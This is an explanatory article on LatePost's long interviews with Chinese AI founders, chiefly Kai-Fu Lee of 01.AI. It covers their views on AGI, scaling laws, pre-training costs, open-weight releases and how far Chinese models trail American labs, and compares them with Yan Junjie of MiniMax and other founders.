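# Chinese AI founders on AGI, scaling and risk in their LatePost interviews

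## LatePost and its interviews with AI founders

LatePost (晚点) is a Chinese business news outlet that publishes mainly on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app. It first covered China's big internet companies. Since the boom in large language models, it has also published long question-and-answer interviews with the founders of Chinese AI startups. The founders discuss whether their companies still aim at artificial general intelligence, what they can afford to spend on training, and how they compare with American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

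Most public information about LatePost's ownership comes from Huang Junjie, its chief editor and a partner in the business. In Telum Media's undated interview *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*, Huang said that the magazine Caijing holds a minority stake but did not name the majority owner. Huang also said LatePost had 14 reporters and editors and was hiring, so the newsroom may well be larger now. Huang was previously chief writer at CBN Weekly and co-founded the news site Qdaily, according to Telum Media's *LatePost appoints new Chief Editor (Beijing)*. Cheng Manqi reports on AI for the outlet.

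WeChat limits how many posts an account can publish in a day, and its users mostly come across stories that friends have shared. Huang thought this favoured articles that people consider valuable. LatePost publishes long pieces and a brief daily news service, which began with stock-market listings. The founder interviews are long pieces that appear under the label 晚点对话, roughly "LatePost in conversation". Gao Honghao co-hosts LatePost's podcast, LateTalk (晚点聊). Telum Media's *LatePost rolls out LateTalk* lists the podcast's subjects as the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption.

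LatePost also breaks news about AI companies. In July 2026 it reported on an internal letter in which Tang Jie, founder of the model developer Zhipu, announced a research plan called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). A letter to staff differs from an interview as evidence because no reporter could ask Tang what a phrase meant or when a decision took effect.

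### Terms the founders use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, but founders use the term loosely. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the startup 01.AI, spoke about AGI to the state newspaper People's Daily in an interview that his company reposted, *人民日报专访李开复*. He defined it as an agent whose overall intelligence exceeds that of any human, and said he hoped to see it within ten years. In the same answer, he said ChatGPT already had "general" intelligence because it could range over human knowledge as a university student does. A founder who says that a company is "pursuing AGI" could therefore mean a product like ChatGPT, which was already on sale, or a machine perhaps a decade away.

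A scaling law is the observed pattern that models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Researchers usually measure the improvement as a fall in "loss", which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In a common form, L = L₀ + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), L₀ is the error that no amount of growth removes, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about a fifth less avoidable error. Cutting the remainder by another fifth would take another tenfold increase. A founder can therefore believe that the law holds and still judge that the next increase is not worth the money.

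Yan Junjie, founder of the startup MiniMax, traces his belief in scaling to a 2014 internship at Baidu, where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly with more data and chips. He told this story to the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post.

Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. Companies that make their own models do it, while companies that adapt someone else's do not, so a rumour that a startup has "abandoned pre-training" is very damaging. Yu (2023) wrote in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips were commonly considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and cited a report that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 such processors.

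An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The founders usually call this "open source", though they tend to release less than that term implies. When MiniMax opened its models in 2025, it released the weights but, as Turing Post notes, not its training infrastructure.

### The companies

Lee, a veteran technology investor, founded 01.AI in 2023. *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Rai, 2024) reports that it became a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion, within eight months. Its models are called Yi. In January 2025 Lee announced that the company would stop pursuing very large models, and it later built its business around DeepSeek's. *彭博社对话李开复*, a post on 01.AI's site, describes a platform that helps enterprises use DeepSeek's models. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) records that Lee was still chief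 executive in February 2026 and was by then promoting AI agents for businesses.

MiniMax was founded in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Yan had been a vice president at SenseTime, a computer-vision company, and he set out to build models that handle text, speech and video together. MiniMax's best-known consumer products are Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, a video generator. The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, one day after Zhipu.

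Zhipu makes the GLM models. Chief executive Zhang Peng and his co-founders spun it out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026).

Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google Brain and Meta AI, co-founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company makes the Kimi chatbot, and its backers came to include Alibaba and Tencent.

DeepSeek has the most unusual origin of the five. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100 chips by 2021. In 2023 he used the fund's money and machines to start DeepSeek, with AGI as its declared aim. DeepSeek publishes its models openly and, as of Liang's 2024 interview, had taken no outside investment.

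### Who interviewed whom

One LatePost founder interview, with Kai-Fu Lee, is easy to access and read at length in English. The text is Wallstreetcn's repost, *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), dated 9 January. LatePost spoke to Lee the day after reports were published that 01.AI had given up pre-training, was short of money and was about to sell itself to Alibaba. Lee said he agreed to talk because he felt the need to clarify.

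The piece opens with an introduction in which the reporters summarize the news, quote from the conversation and describe the Beijing building where Lee had founded both his investment firm and 01.AI. Model researchers from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were about to move in. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on AI that year. The questions and answers follow, under headings made mostly from Lee's phrases, with bracketed notes for readers who do not know the products.

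The follow-up questions provide much of the interview's value. When Lee said 01.AI had given up on the largest models "quite early", the reporter asked when that was, and then when exactly he had decided. Lee said it was between May and June 2024 and named a model, Yi-X-Large. The reporters also told him they had heard that 01.AI might move its games business into a subsidiary with separate financing, and Lee confirmed that there were preparations.

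LatePost had interviewed Lee once before, in May 2024, when 01.AI released its Yi-Large model. The later interview repeatedly refers to the first, chiefly to Lee's ambition to build a trillion-dollar "Microsoft of the AGI era".

LatePost has also interviewed Yan Junjie, but English-language sources often quote him without naming the outlet that interviewed him. For instance, KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) quotes Yan as wishing that MiniMax had gone open source on its first day, but attributes the remark only to "a recent interview", which is not enough to credit it to LatePost.

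The list covers only two founders and three interviews, and a reader can check only one text at length. Articles published inside WeChat are hard to find from outside it, so LatePost's archive may well hold more interviews, including conversations with the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot or the rival startups StepFun and Baichuan.

Two better-known founders, Liang and Yang, are easy to add to the list by mistake, but they gave the following interviews to other outlets. Liang gave his two famous interviews to Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Yu Lili conducted both and Liu Jing edited them. Yang's long interview of February 2024 appeared on the account of Overseas Unicorn, whose interviewers signed as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi. ChinaTalk translated it as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.

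| Date | Founder | Outlet | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Waves | High-Flyer's move into large models |
| 21 February 2024 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Overseas Unicorn | A few months after the launch of Kimi |
| May 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | LatePost | Release of Yi-Large |
| 17 July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Waves | Price war after the release of DeepSeek V2 |
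| January 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | LatePost | Reports that 01.AI was in trouble |

Zhipu's Zhang Peng has also given a long interview to Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investors' site Xueqiu. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* presents it in English.

The attributions matter because the founders were in very different positions. Liang told Yu in July 2024 that DeepSeek's destination was AGI and that money had never been its problem. Six months later, Lee told LatePost that pursuing AGI required ample, even unlimited, ammunition, and that his first job was to obtain some. Attributing Liang's answers to LatePost would make the founders it interviewed seem far more confident than its own interviews support.

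### Limits of the interviews as evidence

LatePost edits what it publishes, and the January 2025 piece shows the effect because some of Lee's answers appear in both the introduction and the transcript. The reporter asked whether the Microsoft dream had been shattered. In the transcript Lee replies, "Of course not, but I won't think about it for now." The introduction replaces the second half of that sentence with an ellipsis, which makes Lee seem more defiant than he was.

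The headline on the repost, that 01.AI will no longer pursue AGI, errs in the opposite direction, if anything. Lee never quite said so. When the reporter asked him directly, he answered with the remark about ammunition. But he had just described training ultra-large models as the pursuit of AGI and said that 01.AI had given it up, so the headline is a fair inference.

Reporters also choose the topics. Safety seldom comes up, which may reflect the interviewers' interests as much as the founders'.

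A founder's motive for speaking also matters. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported that Lee, at the launch of a new model on 16 October 2024, denied that 01.AI had left pre-training and said it never would. By the account he later gave LatePost, he had cancelled Yi-X-Large at least three months before that launch. Both statements can be true, since 01.AI kept pre-training smaller models. But an investor who heard only the October denial would not have learned that the company had dropped its largest planned model. LatePost's May 2024 interview was out of date within weeks, because Lee discussed Yi-X-Large in it as a current plan and then abandoned the model.

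Some of Lee's statements deserve more weight than others. His admission that 01.AI could not afford to build its own teacher model (a large model whose outputs help to train smaller, cheaper ones) is fairly strong evidence, because it was embarrassing for a company that had sold itself on its models, though it also helped him justify the arrangement with Alibaba. His assurance that the change of course "wasn't a passive adjustment" is much weaker evidence, because any chief executive would have said the same that week and nobody outside the company can check it. He would not disclose whether Alibaba was paying for the staff it took over, and he referred the question of Alibaba's motives to Alibaba.

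These pressures have probably grown since. MiniMax and Zhipu now answer to public shareholders, and both were seeking a second listing in mainland China by mid-2026 to help pay for computing power, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

Translation is another source of doubt. The English text of Lee's interview appears to be machine-translated. LatePost's name is an ordinary Chinese expression for "late" or "later", so the interviewer appears variously as "Late Night", "Late Point" and "Later", while 01.AI becomes "Zero One Infinity" or "Zero One Technology". Those errors are harmless, but a more serious one concerns 推理, which can mean either reasoning or inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer. In the English text, Lee praises "a very fast reasoning model" in a passage that is clearly about how quickly a model runs, and a reader could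 easily think he means a model built to reason.

Human translators also differ. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that there was some merit in what ChinaTalk translates as "the Asian mindset towards commercialization". *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a second translation, translates the same phrase as "Oriental utilitarianism". Readers can compare these two versions, but the machine translation may be the only English version of Lee's LatePost interview, so it is safer to rely on it for the general meaning of an answer than for the exact wording.

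## Whether a startup should keep chasing AGI by scaling

In his January 2025 interview, Kai-Fu Lee made the fullest case LatePost has published for a startup to leave the race for the largest models. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has argued for staying in it, mostly in conversations with other outlets. Both men care a great deal about efficiency, but they disagree about whether a company with limited money should spend it on better models or on products that earn revenue now.

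### What 01.AI gave up and what it kept

When 01.AI released Yi-Large in May 2024, it was already planning a bigger successor, Yi-X-Large. In the interview that Wallstreetcn reposted, Lee said he had realised that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap, and he cancelled the successor in May or June. By the third quarter he thought the company needed a wider change. He discussed it with Alibaba, an existing investor, and in January 2025 the two companies set up a joint laboratory for industrial models. Most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff moved there and became Alibaba employees. A small team stayed at 01.AI to adapt models for applications.

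01.AI kept training smaller models. Its best was Yi-Lightning, released in October 2024, a "mixture of experts" in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text. Lee said it was several times faster than Yi-Large and cost a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a rule for when to stop pre-training, he said no company should be obsessed with it once its results are no better than those of open models. He thought Yi-Lightning's results were still better, and promised to be pragmatic if that changed.

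It probably changed soon, since 01.AI later built its business around DeepSeek's models. That decision is harder to reconcile with Lee's October 2024 promise never to abandon pre-training than anything he told LatePost in January.

### Lee's three reasons

Lee told LatePost that only large companies could afford to keep developing very large models, that scaling was slowing down, and that startups now had to show they could make money much sooner.

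Lee's cost figures are the most persuasive part of his argument. He said running 5,000 or 10,000 chips would cost $200–300 million a year. That is 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue, which was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Lee thought a startup losing five, ten or twenty times its revenue would fail once investors began asking questions. Even if revenue had grown fivefold in 2025, roughly what he was hoping for, the chips would still have cost three or four times that revenue.

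Lee also said that older AI companies, such as SenseTime, generally had six to eight years before they had to show accounts fit for a stock-market listing, but that large-model startups get less time because they spend money faster. The reporter asked whether a particularly impressive model could give a startup more time. Lee agreed that it could, but said no Chinese company had built a big enough lead. When the reporter suggested DeepSeek, he said it might need further observation. His answer was soon out of date, because DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model later that month.

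Lee illustrated the slowdown in scaling with an example about chips. He said that going from one chip to ten can give the value of 9.5 chips, while going from 100,000 to a million may give the value of only 300,000. In the first case, the nine added chips are on average about 94% as useful as the original one. In the second, the 900,000 added chips are on average about 22% as useful as the original 100,000, assuming those were fully productive. The figures are illustrative, not measurements, and Lee did not define "value".

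That omission matters because scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so each further gain costs more even when the law holds perfectly. Lee accepted that more computing power and data still brought progress, but he argued on business grounds that the progress no longer justified the investment.

He also made a technical claim, citing OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that internet data was running out like a fossil fuel while computing power kept growing. A real shortage could weaken the scaling law itself, since models need more data as they grow. Zhang Peng of Zhipu is less inclined to treat any one shortage as permanent. In the interview that Geopolitechs presented in English, he said the main bottleneck changes over time. Many people once thought it was algorithms, he said, and later began to worry about data.

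But the slowdown cannot explain why Lee cancelled Yi-X-Large. He said he saw clear diminishing returns in September and October 2024, at least two months after dropping the model. The slowdown is also hard to apply to a company of 01.AI's size, which was considering using thousands of chips, while the heavy losses in Lee's example began somewhere beyond 100,000. If his numbers were roughly right, the richest laboratories were gaining little from their extra spending, which should have made it easier for a small company to stay close to them.

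Some Chinese observers have drawn that more hopeful conclusion. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the AGI-Next summit, whose speakers appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). A summary on the investors' site Longport described diminishing returns as an opening for China because they would force everyone to compete on efficiency.

### Teacher models and fast models

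Lee thought very large models were useful mainly for training smaller ones. A large "teacher" model can label data, which makes later training more effective, and it can also generate new examples. Lee said that a model like Yi-Lightning stops improving after a certain amount of data, and that synthetic data can improve it further, though it can't fully replace real data.

Lee gave Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. He believed that Anthropic was holding back its largest model, Opus, because it was slow and expensive to sell and because competitors would use it to train their own models. He argued that it made more sense to keep Opus for training the mid-sized Sonnet and then sell Sonnet. He expected OpenAI to use its next large model in a similar way. Lee was interpreting two rivals' decisions from the outside, and Anthropic has since put newer Opus models on general sale. But a company can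 use a large model to train a smaller one whether or not it also sells the large one.

The argument for relying on Alibaba is that it can spread the cost of a teacher model across many models and products, whereas 01.AI would have had to recover it from a handful. Lee compared the large model to an operating system like Android, which nobody rebuilds to make a good phone app. When the reporter asked whether he had chosen to "hug the big leg", a Chinese idiom for attaching oneself to someone powerful, he happily accepted the phrase.

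The weakness of this approach is that it may leave 01.AI with little to sell. Alibaba makes small models too, and the reporter asked why 01.AI should keep training its own. Lee's answer depended entirely on Yi-Lightning staying better than the free alternatives.

The reporter then asked whether Lee's case was undermined by inference-time scaling, the method OpenAI's o1 uses to improve its answers by computing for longer before it replies. Lee thought it strengthened his case. If one model takes one second per reasoning step and another takes five, the user of the slower model waits four seconds longer on a one-step question and may not care. On a twenty-step question, the faster model takes 20 seconds and the slower one takes 100, which may make the slower one unusable.

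But mistakes also multiply. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish twenty steps without an error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. If larger models make fewer mistakes, they also have an advantage in long chains of reasoning, which Lee did not address. Longport's *MiniMax Talks About the Survival Battle of Large Models* quotes Liu Hua of MiniMax, who drew the opposite lesson from the same development. He said he had not felt scaling slow down at all, and counted inference as another area where scaling worked.

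### Yan's case for putting the model first

Yan's views come mainly from interviews with outlets other than LatePost and are included here for comparison with Lee's. He told Global Times that the model itself is the real product. In an interview quoted by KrASIA, he called it a "massive misconception" that more users make a model improve faster, and said this belief was leading Chinese companies to spend enormous sums on buying traffic. Turing Post reports that MiniMax does not aim for monthly active users and that Yan considers daily users a poor guide to a model's intelligence.

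Lee also disliked paying for users. He told LatePost that some consumer apps stop growing as soon as the advertising stops. But he concluded that a startup should find customers who would pay now, especially businesses. Yan, by contrast, thinks that chasing revenue too early distorts technical decisions, and that business customers push a model towards narrow, predictable tasks. He does value consumer products for the varied, messy data they produce. This is slightly at odds with his remarks about user numbers, although he could reasonably say that variety matters more than volume.

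Yan's answer to a chip shortage is to get more from each chip. According to Turing Post, he said that "when computing power is insufficient, you don't give up on scaling" but try to make scaling laws work several times faster. In 2023, MiniMax put more than 80% of its computing power into mixture-of-experts models. Its early attempts failed, and it had no usable version until late that year.

MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, has 456 billion parameters and relies mostly on linear attention, in which doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the work. In ordinary attention the work quadruples, because the model compares every fragment of the text with every other. KrASIA reports that MiniMax-01 performed about as well as GPT-4o on several tests at a tenth of the computing cost. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's costs, so the size of that saving is uncertain.

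This approach could be worthwhile by Lee's own arithmetic. In his example, 900,000 extra chips triple the value of the first 100,000. A design that tripled the output of each chip would achieve the same result without any extra chips. But rivals can copy a published design and run it on far more chips, so the advantage may not last long.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot was optimistic for a related reason. In the conversations translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he said that scaling and next-word prediction form a first layer of AGI technology that is the same for every company. Startups can distinguish themselves only where the technology has not yet converged, and he thought there was still a lot of room to do so. He did not say this to LatePost either.

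### When the founders expect AGI

LatePost's reporter did not ask Lee when AGI would arrive, and he gave no date. The closest question was about a hypothetical "Super Agent" that could free people from tedious work. Lee replied that he would keep doing the work he loved, as long as AI had not replaced it.

He had been more forthcoming a month earlier, when he told a conference that AGI was likely in about seven years, or around the end of 2031, as Sun (2024) reported in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. That broadly matches the hope he expressed to People's Daily of seeing AGI within ten years. So Lee left the race even though he expected AGI fairly soon, because he doubted that 01.AI could cover its costs until then.

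Yan said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AGI is bound to come, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). This prediction does not cover when AGI will arrive.

He comes closest to giving a timetable when he discusses error rates. In July 2024 he put them at 60–70% for Chinese models and 30–40% for GPT-4, and thought a "killer" AI app on the scale of WeChat or TikTok would take at least three years (Sun, 2024, *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax*). Turing Post later described the stages he sees in AI's development. From 2023 to 2026, models are useful but still fail 20–30% of the time. In the next stage, errors fall to about 3% and AI reliably outperforms the average person. That is well short of the definition of AGI Lee gave People's Daily, under which AI must surpass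 every human, though some people would call it AGI.

### What happened to the startups that continued

Moonshot is the clearest counterexample to Lee's claim that startups could not build the largest models. In July 2026, three years after its founding, it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTechNews.com's profile *Yang Zhilin* (2026) calls it China's most advanced open-weight model so far and reports that it topped many benchmarks. Alibaba and Tencent were among Moonshot's backers, so Lee was right that large companies' money would matter, but wrong that the models would have to be built inside those companies.

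Cheaper training methods also weakened Lee's argument about cost. DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model with 671 billion parameters, cost $5.576 million to train, according to KrASIA, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Such savings, according to the article, depend on improving algorithms, model design, hardware and software together.

The V3 figure is 2–3% of the $200–300 million a year that Lee said it cost to run 5,000 or 10,000 chips. The comparison makes DeepSeek look cheaper than it was, because the V3 figure covers one training run and leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of serving users. Lee was right to care about efficiency, but developers could cut the cost of large models as well as small ones.

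The stock-market listings of Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that investors were more patient than Lee expected. MiniMax listed in just over four years, compared with the six to eight years Lee gave for the previous generation, and it planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on research into large models. It still had an adjusted net loss of $250 million in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Longport's report on its annual results.

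MiniMax's revenue has since grown quickly, from an annualized $100 million at the end of 2025 to an estimated $800 million in August 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's page *MiniMax*. On those figures, the 2025 loss was two and a half times annualized revenue at year-end, which is heavy but below the range that Lee considered fatal. The August estimate does not show whether the company has stopped losing money. By November, the headline of TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax* (2026) described MiniMax as in a falling cycle.

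Lee also predicted in January 2025 that within three years nobody would think of any business as a "large model company", because each would be known for its products. The prediction has a year left. Yan moved some way towards this view on the results call, where he described MiniMax as turning from a large-model company into a platform company. But he measures a platform's value by multiplying the intelligence of its models by the amount of text they process, so he still puts the model first.

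01.AI survived, and Lee has kept to the course he described to LatePost. He said then that general-purpose agents would take time, but 01.AI was already building specialised ones for law, games and finance. In February 2026, according to Li, he called 2026 "Year Zero" for businesses deploying teams of agents. The success of Moonshot and MiniMax does not show that 01.AI could have done the same. 01.AI's head of pre-training, Huang Wenhao, had already left in 2024. When LatePost asked about that and other departures, Lee said that some people wanted to pursue AGI and others might have been unable to resist the salaries at bigger companies.

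## Open models and competition with American labs

01.AI could stop building large models and stay in business partly because DeepSeek released its own for free. Lee treats open models as competitors, since his rule is that pre-training is worthwhile only while it beats them. Each good free release raises the standard that customers expect, and a mid-ranking developer that can't beat it has to stop pre-training.

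Lee did not tell LatePost whether a startup should release its own weights. 01.AI sold Yi-Lightning as a service, at 0.99 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Lee said in October 2024 that the company made a small profit at this price, according to TMTPost. If a free model had matched Yi-Lightning's quality, 01.AI would have had little to sell besides hosting.

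### Why developers give models away

Yan Junjie has made a clearer case for open release, though not in an interview that can be credited to LatePost. According to KrASIA, he gave reputation as the reason, saying that a company needs a "technology brand" because technical progress drives the industry more than anything else. Until then, people knew MiniMax mainly for its apps, such as Talkie, which reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users by December 2024. Engineers can learn little about a model from an app's popularity, but they can download and test open weights themselves.

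Reputation can also help with recruitment. Liang Wenfeng told Waves in July 2024 that closed models held off rivals only temporarily, and that publishing research made a company more attractive to the people it wanted to hire. Yan told Global Times in early 2026 that talent was the industry's biggest barrier, but he did not present open release as a solution.

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, explained how open release brings in developers (translated by ChinaTalk). In 2023, a junior colleague urged him to release a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the team had built only for cheap experiments. Lin thought it almost unusable, but many students could not afford to experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version, and the colleague argued that a smaller one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a size in between.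 Users also noticed that when Qwen's image editor removed a person from a picture, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. Lin said his team would never have thought of this fault.

Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so developers who start with a free Qwen model may become paying customers. MiniMax has no comparable cloud business. *Inside MiniMax’s Global AI Platform Experiment* interprets MiniMax's open release of M2.7 as an attempt to get other companies to build their software on the model.

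Open weights let other companies run a model on their own chips, which should help a developer that has too few of its own. But those companies can also sell access to the model for less than its developer charges.

MiniMax's later releases broadly fit Yan's stated preference. In January 2025, it introduced four models in ten days. KrASIA lists the language and vision models as open, but not the video and speech models. China Daily's *Shanghai AI company launches open-source model* (2025) reported that MiniMax openly released M1, a reasoning model, that June. According to People's Daily, Yan wrote on the day of M1's release that he felt for the first time that the mountains could be crossed. M2 followed under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

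However, MiniMax has become less open about its methods. It published a 68-page technical paper with MiniMax-01 but none with M2, and did not disclose M2's training data or specific training methods, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. That makes sense for a company that wants developers to use its models but does not want rivals to learn how to build them.

### Chips and money

Lee told LatePost that Chinese companies face chip limits and raise far less money, at far lower valuations, than similar American companies. He did not say how many chips 01.AI lacked, or whether the obstacle was price or American export controls. He said a startup that spent $500 million a year would face scrutiny at once, even if it had raised more than $1 billion.

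Some of the pressure on 01.AI came from inside China. LatePost's introduction notes that ByteDance's reported $7 billion AI budget was more than the leading Chinese model startups had raised combined. Liang, by contrast, had a hedge fund behind him, and he told Waves that his problem was the ban on advanced chips.

Lee had sounded more confident in October 2024, when he told TMTPost that funding and chips would not be an issue for China's six leading model startups as long as they had the talent and determination. But he was talking then about models like Yi-Lightning, which cost $3–4 million and took about a month and a half to train on 2,000 chips. His comments to LatePost about chip limits concerned much larger models, so the two statements do not flatly contradict each other.

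Lee's prices are harder to reconcile. His October figures work out at about $1.40–1.85 per chip-hour, and the yearly costs he gave LatePost in January at about $3.40–4.60, if the lower cost goes with the smaller number of chips. He may have had better chips in mind in January, or included other costs. But his estimate was higher when he wanted to explain why 01.AI had cut back than when he wanted to show that startups could afford pre-training.

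### Lee's five-month gap

Lee also said in October 2024 that 01.AI was only five months behind OpenAI. He based this on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, released that month, ranked above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May.

In January, Lee told LatePost that the top American models had "absolutely better performance", while DeepSeek and Yi-Lightning offered good value for money. This is consistent with his October estimate of a five-month gap, but that estimate was probably too low. When he gave it, OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, which he discussed at the same event, so he was measuring the gap with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best.

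A later comparison of benchmark scores also suggests a wider gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the best open model almost ten months behind in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. The comparison does not test Yi-Lightning directly, but Lee told LatePost that DeepSeek's advantages were similar to 01.AI's.

Lee did not expect 01.AI to catch up with its American rivals. He told TMTPost that they were training on 100,000 chips and 01.AI on 2,000. He thought staying about six months behind would be a good result, and that doing better might require an unprecedented algorithm.

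### Whether efficiency can make up for fewer chips

The speakers at AGI-Next took up this problem a year after Lee's LatePost interview. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned against reading too much into the success of Chinese open models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says the gap with America "might still be widening". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives the milder "may not have narrowed". Tang reasoned that most American models are closed, so leading among open models does not mean leading overall.

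Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research on next-generation models, while his team used most of its computing power just to meet delivery commitments.

If the scaling formula's illustrative exponent of 0.1 applied to computing power, a lab with a tenth as much as its competitor would have about 26% more avoidable error, and a lab with a hundredth would have about 58% more. Better methods might make up for the difference, but a company that publishes its methods along with its weights will find the advantage harder to keep.

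Lin saw some hope in having fewer chips. He thought rich labs wasted them, while poorer labs had to design their algorithms and computing systems together. He also regretted not pushing Alibaba's chip designers harder in 2021. They needed three years to produce a chip, and asked him whether models would still use the Transformer, today's dominant architecture, by then. He could not tell them, but the architecture did last.

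Tang proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment. But customers may care more about having the best model than about how cheaply a developer made it. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, gave the example of an employee with ten tasks a day. A strong model might complete eight or nine, and a weaker one five or six. The employee does not know which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so checking its work takes extra effort. Yao said this was why many Americans would pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one cost $20 or $50.

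This is a serious problem for Lee's strategy, since he was selling businesses value for money. It matters less for routine work that a cheap model already does reliably. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, similarly says that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, but that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. Yao thought the probability was "quite high", though he said China needed to overcome its weakness in chipmaking and find more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. ChinaTalk's transcript has no figure from Tang or the fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

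Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) presented one speaker's estimate as a consensus when it reported that leaders put the chance "within 20%". When Global Times asked Yan about a similar figure, he did not give his own. He said China already had the ingredients for developing large models, and that the gap was smaller in models that handle images and sound because OpenAI had worked on those for less time than on text.

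### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. On this measure, Moonshot is well ahead of Amazon in open models, even though Moonshot is a Chinese startup short of chips and Amazon is one of America's richest companies.

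Other estimates are mostly between three and six months. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in 2025 and later found an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

| Period | Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
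| October 2024 | Lee, to TMTPost | Yi-Lightning and GPT-4o, by users' votes | 5 months |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best overall models | 3 months on average |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
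| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

The difference between public and private test scores suggests that some open models do better on familiar benchmarks than on new problems. If so, a three-month lag on public scores understates the gap a customer would notice.

A lag in days also hides how much the leading models have improved. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, scored K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). These comparisons leave out any stronger models that labs have not released.

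The lag may also depend on access to American models. Lee believed Anthropic's competitors used Opus as a teacher for their own models, a practice now usually called distillation. American security agencies have since accused Chinese developers of it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is some evidence, but a better score cannot show what was in the training data. If distillation contributes a lot, the gap could widen as American labs get better at preventing it.

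### Signs that open release may not last

Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described an intention until the weights appeared. Raschka counted the model as open-weight by December, so the delay seems to have been short. But a company could also choose to sell a model exclusively for longer than twelve days before releasing its weights.

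Moonshot's price gives it a reason to do that. According to Willison, it charged $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5. MiniMax had charged $1.20 for M2, which Yan described as a tenth of what leading rivals charged. Moonshot therefore has more to lose than MiniMax did if other companies host its model and undercut it.

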